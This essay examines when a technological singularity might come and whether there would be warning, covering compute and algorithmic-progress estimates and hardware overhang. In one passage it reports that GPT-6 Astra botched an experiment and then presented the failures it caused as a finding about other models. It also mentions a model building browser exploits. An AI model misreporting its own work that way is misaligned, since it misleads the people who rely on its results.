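# When the technological singularity might come, and whether it would come with warning

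## The singularity and the objection that it is too far off to matter

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow or control. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar idea by the 1950s, borrowing a word that mathematicians use for a point where a quantity becomes infinite. For decades, the idea interested mostly futurists and science-fiction writers. Then, in July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that the singularity had arrived. That October, Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. The word has at least three senses, and how believable these claims are depends partly on which one is meant.

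### What the word means

The oldest sense of "singularity" is the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Writers now use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, and "intelligence explosion" for AI improving AI so fast that years of progress take months or less.

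Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the word "singularity" with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge accepted Good's loop, writing that minds greater than ours would create greater ones "on a still-shorter time scale", but stressed that our present models of the world would stop working at that point, because the minds shaping events would be beyond the understanding of anyone doing the modelling. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that such minds would be beyond our understanding. Aaronson argues that past a modest threshold every computer can simulate every other, only slower or faster, so people could in principle understand what a much quicker mind was doing "by playing it in extreme slow motion". But understanding gained that slowly would be little help to someone who has to act in time.

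The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. He plots transistor density, economic output, the cost of DNA sequencing and much else on logarithmic scales, and finds exponential growth nearly everywhere. He expects it to continue until it meets physical limits, with a singularity around 2045. A reader of Aaronson's essay objected that an exponential never reaches infinity, so there is nothing singular about it. Aaronson replied that the idea also assumes that the bursts of growth keep getting shorter. If the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on never exceeds 20. No physical quantity does that, as Kurzweil knows, but the sum shows how a curve can rise slowly for a long time and then become vertical.

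All three senses depend on how AI improves, which takes a few terms to describe. A modern AI system is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is the search for good values for those numbers. Developers feed the network huge amounts of text and other data, then give it practice tasks, and after each batch a program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next outputs. Running the trained network, or model, means using the finished numbers to do work, and many copies can run at once if there are enough chips. The hardware is the chips and the data centers around them. The software is the algorithms, the data and the training methods. Compute is the amount of calculation available for training or running AI systems, which engineers count in elementary arithmetic operations. More hardware provides more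 compute, and better software makes AI systems more capable with the same amount of compute.

### The objection

The usual reason for leaving all this to a later generation is that machines are still too dim. In steps, the argument runs:

1. To threaten humanity as a whole, an AI would have to exceed human ability.
2. Today's AI lacks even low-level competence, meaning the abilities of a simple animal or basic common sense.
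3. AI must climb the steps in between one at a time, at a pace people can see.
4. So people will have ample notice.

The best-known version of the objection comes from the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fear of superintelligence to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". The blogger Scott Alexander, who quotes the line in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), had also heard the objection that AIs are not yet as smart as rats. Alexander largely granted the point, noting that no AI of the day could pass a first-grade reading test. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, argues that no machine understands the physical world as well as a house cat does, so it is premature to design controls for machines that outthink people.

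Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, put more weight on premise 3. In a 2017 essay on mistaken predictions about AI, he argued that superintelligence will not take anyone by surprise, because a long series of less capable and less troublesome machines will come first, and people will adjust to each. The objection depends on this premise, since a rat-level machine is reassuring only if the path from a rat's intelligence to Einstein's is long and visible.

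Aaronson's case is more careful than any of these, and odder. It starts from a habit of theoretical computer scientists, who respond to a question nobody can answer by looking for an easier one that has to be answered first. A great many such questions come before human-level AI. From some early experience in the field, Aaronson guessed, "if I were forced at gunpoint", that getting there would be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", with room for surprises along the way. Yet Aaronson also writes in the same essay that even the greatest mathematicians could not tell how far they were from their goals. If that is so, human-level AI could also be near without our being able to tell.

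Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this complaint in the comments under the essay. He wrote that Aaronson was "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". A problem feels hard to anyone who does not know how to solve it, whether the solution is five years away or a hundred. Yudkowsky added, without giving evidence, that powered flight and atomic energy both looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. His logical point does not depend on those examples, but it does not support the view that AI is close either, because not knowing how to build AI is equally poor grounds for predicting a near or a distant date. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, asked how many goals people have ever reached through centuries of slow work with visible progress in each decade, and could think of only a few.

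### The reply, and three claims to keep apart

The reply to the objection is that AI improves through both better programs and better hardware, and the two gains combine, so ability can grow faster than someone watching only one of them would expect. Progress may look slow through the early steps and then speed through the later ones, so a serious danger could appear sooner than people expect or can prepare for. Someone who argues this way can accept premise 2 in full and agree that machines are as dim as rats, but disputes premise 3, which assumes that AI advances in steady, visible steps.

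Alexander shows how much the amount of warning depends on the gaps between levels of intelligence. If the village idiot scores 60 on an invented scale, the average person 100 and Einstein 200, machines that gain two points a year need seventy years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, which is plenty of time to notice and prepare. If the scores are instead 90, 98 and 100, machines improving at the same rate need only five years, and they go from average to Einstein in the last one.

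The second spacing is Alexander's guess based on evolution, which took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees and only about five million to get from chimpanzees to people. The steps that were quick for evolution may not be easy for engineers. Still, premise 3 implicitly assumes the first spacing, and its defenders seldom justify that assumption.

Alexander also uses Ng's joke to make the opposite point. He imagines a hundred colonists on Mars, which has room for ten billion people. If their population doubles every twenty years, they take more than five centuries to fill three-quarters of the planet and about eight years to fill the rest. (Alexander says six years, but the arithmetic gives slightly over eight.) Although the doubling time stays fixed, people who wait for the planet to look crowded get very little warning.

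People in this dispute tend to confuse three claims. The first is that the singularity is near, which is a forecast and needs evidence for a date. The second is that it could be near, which is a weaker claim and holds until someone can rule out the early dates. The third is that it could arrive with little notice. This claim is about lead time, the interval between a recognizable warning and the danger, and it doesn't imply any particular date.

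People hold these claims separately. Kurzweil thinks the singularity is near and draws smooth curves leading up to it, which would give some warning. In his comment, Yudkowsky gives no date and denies that anyone would see it coming. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, holds that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, and adds, "We also might not." He claims only that superintelligence might come soon, so its taking until 2035 would not refute him. Even a proof that AI is a century away would not show whether there would be warning, since it could still arrive abruptly.

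### How able AI is in December 2026

The reply does not challenge premise 2, but later events have made the premise less plausible. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof has been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-grade mathematics problems. Aaronson, whose foggy peaks in 2008 were mathematical ones, responded to the autumn's AI proofs with a two-word exclamation beginning with "holy", repeated four times.

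An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis should also be able to do an office job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could do the regular tasks of staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They graded the results by the standard Epoch applies to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The October round covered six models and eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of the models' work.

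The mistakes are more informative than the score. In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's style and had plenty of examples to copy, but it included so much information that the chart communicated very little. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Making a basic chart was no longer part of the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

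The result was the same with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results, met the employee standard on Epoch's tasks.

This test is small, comes from one employer with exacting habits, and uses an all-or-nothing standard that scores a near miss the same as a complete failure. But a larger test points the same way. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project, in fields such as architecture, animation or data analysis, to a quality that a paying client would accept. When the index began, the best agent managed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the figure had risen about sixfold, to 15.8% for Claude Fable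 5, which still failed on more than four projects in five.

The entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes the same thing as a user. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. The model Fable 5.2 worked out how to turn a tiny light-up keyboard into a games console, without any public instructions that Mollick knew of, and wrote six games for it. It also rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which Mollick thinks would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second included bells for the student to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it identified none of them unprompted.

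### What is left of the ladder

The picture of intelligence as a ladder, with rats near the bottom and Einstein near the top, assumes that abilities arrive in a fixed order. This is roughly true of people and animals, since anyone who can do research mathematics can also copy and paste, but it isn't true of AI. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Anson Ho asked two AI agents early in 2026 to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. One could not reliably select the text, and the other moved the text but invented the footnotes. Those agents are out of date, but AI has long tended to be good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

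Ho uses time horizons to show how wide the gap can be. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than the headline figures. At 100 times shorter, a model with a five-hour horizon on software tasks has a three-minute horizon on these tasks. Strong models also differ from one another in what they do best. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics on Epoch's indices but 164 for software engineering, below the older Fable 5.1's 167.

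So premise 2 is half true, and the true half no longer supports the conclusion. LeCun may well still be right about the cat, but if AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis without first matching a cat, then its lack of a lower ability is no evidence that higher ones are out of reach. Premise 1 is weaker too, at least for harms short of the singularity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did not need to exceed human ability in every area to do this.

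The same unevenness is also a reason not to read the mathematics as proof that the singularity is near. A job consists of many tasks, and the one AI does worst can hold up the rest. Ho warns that people who say a job is "just doing Y", and then predict when AI will do Y, tend to expect automation too soon, because another bottleneck appears once AI can do Y.

An intelligence explosion depends on AI research, because Good's loop requires a machine that can design better machines, whatever else it can or cannot do. But the botched experiment at Epoch was AI research, and it went wrong through a failure of the judgment such research needs. The evaluation group METR (2026) examined this question in another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that the model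 could fully automate AI research and development.

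## How hardware and software progress multiply

Researchers combine hardware and software progress in a single measure called effective compute, which is the physical compute used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. A developer who buys five times as much compute and trains with methods three times as efficient has fifteen times the effective compute.

Unlike physical compute, efficiency has no natural unit, so researchers choose a fixed level of ability, such as a particular exam score, and measure how much less training compute newer methods need to reach it. If last year's methods needed 100 units of compute for that score and this year's need 25, efficiency has risen fourfold.

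Anson Ho gives a real example in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Ho calculates an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year from the extra compute that older GPT models would have needed to match it.

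### How fast each factor is growing

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Most of the recent growth comes from higher spending rather than better chips. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen only 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives about fivefold growth a year, though the periods don't match exactly.

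That growth may slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach their maximum useful length, about nine months, around 2027. The top labs' computing power has also grown faster than the rest of the world's because the labs have taken a larger share of all chips. Epoch AI notes that this cannot continue once they hold most of them.

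Software estimates start at about threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and eight co-authors. It covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold using a different method, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold. Ho's own best guess is now tenfold, including later stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though Ho says it could change from day to day. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), whose title gives the highest of its headline figures.

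### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed to reach an ability falls after some model has first reached it. Later developers have an advantage on this measure because they can train a small model on the outputs of a big one, a technique known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the training compute, according to Ho's review. Distillation very quickly reduces the compute needed for a known ability, but it doesn't produce models more capable than the teacher. The 60-fold figure is therefore useful for estimating how soon many others will be able to copy a new ability, but it is a poor guide to when AI will first reach one.

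*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the price of running a model rather than training it. For a given level of performance, that price falls five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the paper attributes the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

Even researchers who measure the same thing have little data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that the score C depends on training compute F in this way:

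C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the software. Estimating k required models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data. The average k was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given level of capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

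Because k appears in an exponent, a small change in it greatly changes the estimated gain. The gain is fourfold a year with LLaMA 2's value and twentyfold with LLaMA 3.1's. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it. Across the families, their intervals range from no gain to 50-fold.

MIRI estimates progress without such a formula. For each score, it draws a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that score with the least compute. But each line rests on a handful of models, and the result depends on how the lines are averaged. A weighted mean gives 60-fold a year and the median 16-fold. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Ho points out that this approach can go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded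 over twelve months, that would be a 244-million-fold gain.

The labs could settle much of this, but they often keep their training compute secret. Public data is especially scarce on the later stages of training, where much of the recent work has gone. Developers also tune models to the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. The 2024 paper also assumed that every lab has equally good software at any given moment, which Ho now calls clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine, or raise it substantially.

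Growth of several-fold a year is a reasonable estimate, since quite different methods give similar results. More exact figures deserve little weight.

### What multiplying does to a timetable

The number of years needed to reach a gain is the logarithm of the gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At fivefold growth a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes 4.3 years. Adding threefold yearly software progress makes the growth fifteenfold and shortens the time to 2.6 years. With Ho's tenfold figure for software progress, growth is fiftyfold and the time is 1.8 years. A forecast based only on chip performance per dollar, which grows 1.49-fold a year, would put the same gain 17 years away.

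The logarithm also makes the uncertainty matter less than it seems to. The ends of Ho's interval differ by a factor of 25, but combined with fivefold compute growth, the slower end gives a thousandfold gain in three years and the faster end in fifteen months.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power a mind needs. He began with the retina, whose job robot vision programs can partly copy. The retina makes about 10 million detections of edges and motion a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS.

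On this scale, one MIPS was barely insect power, and 100 MIPS matched a housefly. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was worth 3 million MIPS while playing chess, or a thirtieth of human brainpower.

Moravec argued that AI hardly advanced for thirty of its first fifty years, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problem. He was replying to veteran researchers who scoffed at human-level machines within decades and found a few centuries more believable, since half a century of work had barely reached the level of an insect. Computers became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI budgets shrank just as fast. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, researchers went from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and had about 1 MIPS throughout. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year and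 reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

The table shows how long the whole climb takes at that pace and at today's.

| Growth per year | A thousandfold gain | Insect to human (1 to 100 million MIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (hardware in the late 1990s) | 10 years | 26.6 years |
| 5-fold (training compute now) | 4.3 years | 11.4 years |
| 15-fold (with 3-fold software progress) | 2.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 50-fold (with 10-fold software progress) | 1.8 years | 4.7 years |

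The last stretch, from Deep Blue's level to a human's, takes about five years with yearly doubling and about ten months with fiftyfold yearly growth. These figures illustrate growth rates and are not a forecast. Moravec's MIPS measure the speed needed to run a mind, whereas effective compute applies to training one, and brain size is a crude guide to ability.

Moravec forecast that cheap computers would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s. This was cautious given his trend, since doubling every year from 500 MIPS would reach that level by about 2016. He expected the largest supercomputers to be powerful enough within a decade, but thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person.

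### Where the software gains come from

All these calculations treat software progress as a series of steady improvements that each help a small training run as much as a huge one. Ho's review casts doubt on that by comparing GPT-2 with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year implies a millionfold difference in efficiency, but their algorithms aren't very different.

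The 2024 estimate of a threefold improvement a year implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a small modern language model, swapped its parts one at a time for older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most parts contributed little. A better way of encoding the order of words improved efficiency by 44%, and a newer activation function (a small calculation inside the network) improved it by 17%.

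The gains from separate parts also did not simply multiply. Multiplying the individual results for four newer parts predicts a 3.43-fold gain, but Gundlach and colleagues found only a 1.33-fold gain when they swapped all four together. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Even with published estimates for the inventions they could not test, they accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, out of the total of 22,000-fold.

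Gundlach and colleagues found most of the rest by varying the scale. Before 2017 the usual design for language models was the LSTM, which reads a text in order and keeps a running memory. The transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use, compares all parts of a passage at once. They trained both designs with a range of compute budgets. At a thousand trillion operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With thirty times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. Those figures are from the first version of the paper, and a revision from late 2026 gives 7.9 and 29.

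The gap widens because the transformer gains more from each increase in compute. Judging by the fitted curves, ten times more compute removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable error and 14% of the LSTM's. If the curves are extended to the largest compute budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to the first transformers is worth a 352-fold increase in compute. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the switch accounts for 72% of the total. The switch and the 2022 correction, whose benefits both depend on scale, together account for 88%.

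So hardware and software are not independent factors. Suppose developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their training runs. Its lead over the LSTM would still have grown every year, and researchers using the standard method would have recorded steady software progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, describes this as continuing to benefit from a one-time switch, and estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 probably total less than tenfold. The choice of baseline can even determine whether researchers measure any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of growing transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against a plainer transformer.

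If they are right, a slowdown in compute would also slow the measured software gains. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes a similar link. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete.

### How far to trust the experiments

The experiments used tiny transformers, the largest with 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the final runs took three days on eight old graphics chips. The first version of the paper extrapolated from runs of fewer than 10^18 operations to about 10^23, a range over which small errors in the slopes greatly change the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, the 3,360-fold total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A stricter version of the test gave 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent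 changes accounted for most of the gain every time, so the conclusion about where progress came from is more reliable than the total.

The study has other gaps. Researchers spent years learning to tune transformers at scale but never did the same for LSTMs, which might have done better with similar tuning. The study also stops in 2023, before models that reason at length, and includes no experiments on data.

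In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge offers a rival explanation, arguing that much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but now they filter heavily, pay experts to write examples, and have strong models generate more. Ho thinks data accounts for most of the gains, and points out that models improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale.

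The sceptical essay estimates what contributed to one fall in training costs. In early 2019, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. A recent program called nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay roughly attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, five to learning algorithms, 2.5 to fitting the program to the chips and eight to better data. This breakdown is a plausibility check, and nobody has tested the individual factors.

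Other evidence suggests a smaller role for data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the makers of one carefully filtered set claimed a tenfold gain. Data and scale probably both matter, but Ho isn't convinced that either explains the rates of progress researchers have measured. Developers can buy better data a little at a time, so the progress it brings is steady, and it may help without a larger training run. An advantage that grows with scale, by contrast, comes from a rare discovery, and developers need ever more compute to keep gaining from it.

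### Steady growth and surprise

Steady fiftyfold annual growth in effective compute appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Anyone who tracks both hardware and software progress can extend the line to estimate how much effective compute developers will have in two years, though not what models will be able to do with it. This growth supports the claim that the singularity could be near, but gives little support to the claim that it could come without warning, except to people who track only one of the two factors.

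Progress will surprise us only if the rates themselves change. The best recent example of such a change came in September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and Ho's review puts the gain at roughly tenfold. Since then, the best score on Epoch's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

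That is more than double the earlier pace, but the trend steepened rather than jumped. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that extending the old trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They also date the acceleration to about April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models, so reasoning may not be the whole cause.

If effective compute is growing fiftyfold a year, a sudden tenfold gain equals seven months of progress at that rate. A sudden 352-fold gain, the estimated gain from the transformer at 2023 scale, equals eighteen months. But the transformer's gain came gradually. It was perhaps sixfold on small budgets, and developers got the rest over several years as their training runs grew.

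That pattern makes the next such discovery hard to recognize. A method that works very well at large scale may look ordinary in a small test, or even worse than what it replaces, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers could miss it until someone pays for a large run. Small tests can also mislead in the other direction. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Even developers may therefore not know how well a method works until they scale it up.

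Researchers have made two or three discoveries of this kind since 2012, depending on whether reasoning models count. That is too few to estimate the chance of another in a given year, and the rate could change if AI takes over the research. The largest known AI data center now has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. With that much hardware, a new design could show most of its advantage in its first big training run, instead of over several years as the transformer did.

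## Hardware already built when the software arrives

A better AI design can spread very quickly if the machines it needs are already running. Writers on AI use the term "hardware overhang" for existing computing hardware that could run powerful AI as soon as someone finds the software. Suppose human-level AI depends on an insight that nobody has had yet. In the meantime, chips keep getting cheaper, and people buy them for games, web search or weather forecasting. Once someone has the insight and writes the program, copying it takes minutes. If the existing machines can run a million copies, the world goes from no human-level AIs to a million almost at once.

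The software could also come first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive. In that case, according to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), the first powerful AI would be rare until running it became cheaper.

### Why a later discovery makes a bigger jump

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with an argument that Moravec, Vinge and others had made in various forms. The argument is that cheap computers will exceed the processing power of the brain within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI will follow within about two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

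Critics usually attack the second step, since people can own a fast computer without knowing how to make it think. Sandberg largely agrees with them in a summary of the work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. Sandberg suspected that progress depended on rare insights, which adding people would not speed up much, so ten thousand people working for one year would probably do no better than a thousand working for ten.

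Shulman and Sandberg concluded that difficult software could delay human-level AI but make an intelligence explosion more abrupt. If the software turns out to be easy, the first human-level AI will arrive when hardware can barely run it. It will fill one of the largest computers in the world, with little capacity left for a second copy, and an intelligence explosion can at first go no faster than the supply of hardware grows. If the software is hard, hardware will keep improving long after it has become good enough, and there will be room to run many copies of the first AI, or much faster or larger versions of it. Sandberg found it "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

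The longer the software is delayed, the larger the jump. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing at its recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, a budget that just covers the hardware for one artificial mind would cover enough for 54 copies ten years later. It would cover enough for about 2,900 after twenty years and about 157,000 after thirty.

Anna Salamon (2011) pointed out that spare hardware can run an AI faster as well as run more copies of it, because a program, unlike a brain, runs faster on a faster machine. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that copies might spread across the available hardware until AIs outnumbered people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the speed at which an AI could improve as the effort going into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. In his account, an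 overhang lowers the resistance, since the AI's makers can improve its performance just by giving it machines that already exist.

If these writers are right, people who expect a longer wait should also expect a sharper jump when the software arrives. Aaronson guessed that the wait would last centuries or millennia because so much remains to be understood, which is a claim about software. Unless chips stop improving too, a wait that long would leave an enormous hardware overhang. Sandberg also worried that decades of disappointment would make a breakthrough look unlikely, leaving institutions little reason to prepare for one.

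The argument has two weaknesses. First, if progress depends on rare insights that adding people cannot speed up, a million copies of a human-level researcher may not speed them up much either, though faster copies might. Second, the argument treats software as something discovered separately from hardware, but the transformer showed most of its advantage only on large machines. If people generally need big computers to find important ideas or show that they work, software is unlikely to lag decades behind hardware.

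### Machines that could switch to AI

People now use "overhang" for several situations, including machines that are idle or doing other work, a cluster that has trained a new model and can then run many copies of it, and hardware that piles up while developers pause. *Taboo “compute overhang”* advises writers to define the term or avoid it.

The main objection to the idle-machine version is that valuable hardware does not sit idle. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the general argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can probably build a slightly worse one, and if the powerful AI would be worth a fortune, the weaker one would be worth a great deal too. So weaker software should already be using the hardware when stronger software appears, and the hardware's owners should already be buying more.

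A defender of the overhang can answer that this depends on the missing insight. An AI built before the insight may be too weak to use the hardware, while one built just after it can expand onto all of it. That was roughly the situation for much of AI's history. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes what was available before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and the same kind of chip is well suited to training language models. Chip factories could switch to new designs, and vast amounts of text were already digital.

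So there was an overhang, and developers have spent the past four years using it up. According to that essay, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That is very fast, but it still took years, because companies had to redesign chips, persuade factories to make them, and put up buildings with enough electricity to run them. Everyone could see this happening, and investors followed it closely.

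By 2026 there was little spare hardware for better software to use. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, April 2026) reported that the frontier labs feared they had bought too little compute. Rental prices for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chip had been falling as the chips aged, but they began to rise sharply because there was enough demand to keep both old and new chips in use. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November.

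Two apparent exceptions fit the objection quite well. *What if we run out of capacity* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in October 2025 that the company might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in. Those chips lacked finished buildings to go into, so a better algorithm would not have made them usable. In the second case, xAI could not make good use of its Colossus 1 data center, which has computing capacity equal to about 300,000 H100s, so it rented the whole site to Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of a second one.

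However, chips already in use can be switched to other work. AI Impacts defines an overhang by how much hardware people could divert to powerful AI, and the shortage is weak evidence about that amount. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the AI chips operating worldwide. Much of the rest was used to run weaker language models, generate images and video, or select the posts and advertisements people see. A company whose AI could do the work of expert researchers might outbid many of those users for chips.

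OpenAI had roughly 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, so taking over every other AI chip on Earth would have multiplied its supply by seven to ten. All five developers together could have only slightly more than doubled theirs. Those are large gains, but the compute used in training runs has recently grown fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold rise takes only about seventeen months.

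Chip factories are a second reserve, because they can switch from making phone chips to AI chips. When AI took about 15% of the chipmaker TSMC's most advanced production, the AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen estimated that a few more doublings of that share would use up most of the capacity. Switching a factory also takes longer than renting a data center.

Greenblatt and Mallen are interested in this reserve partly because using it would remove a source of warning. If a developer needed ten times more chip production than the normal trend would provide, it would have to build factories, work with many other companies and sell a lot of AI labor to pay for the expansion. That would take time and make the AI's power obvious to governments. A developer that can get dangerous capabilities from existing production skips that stage.

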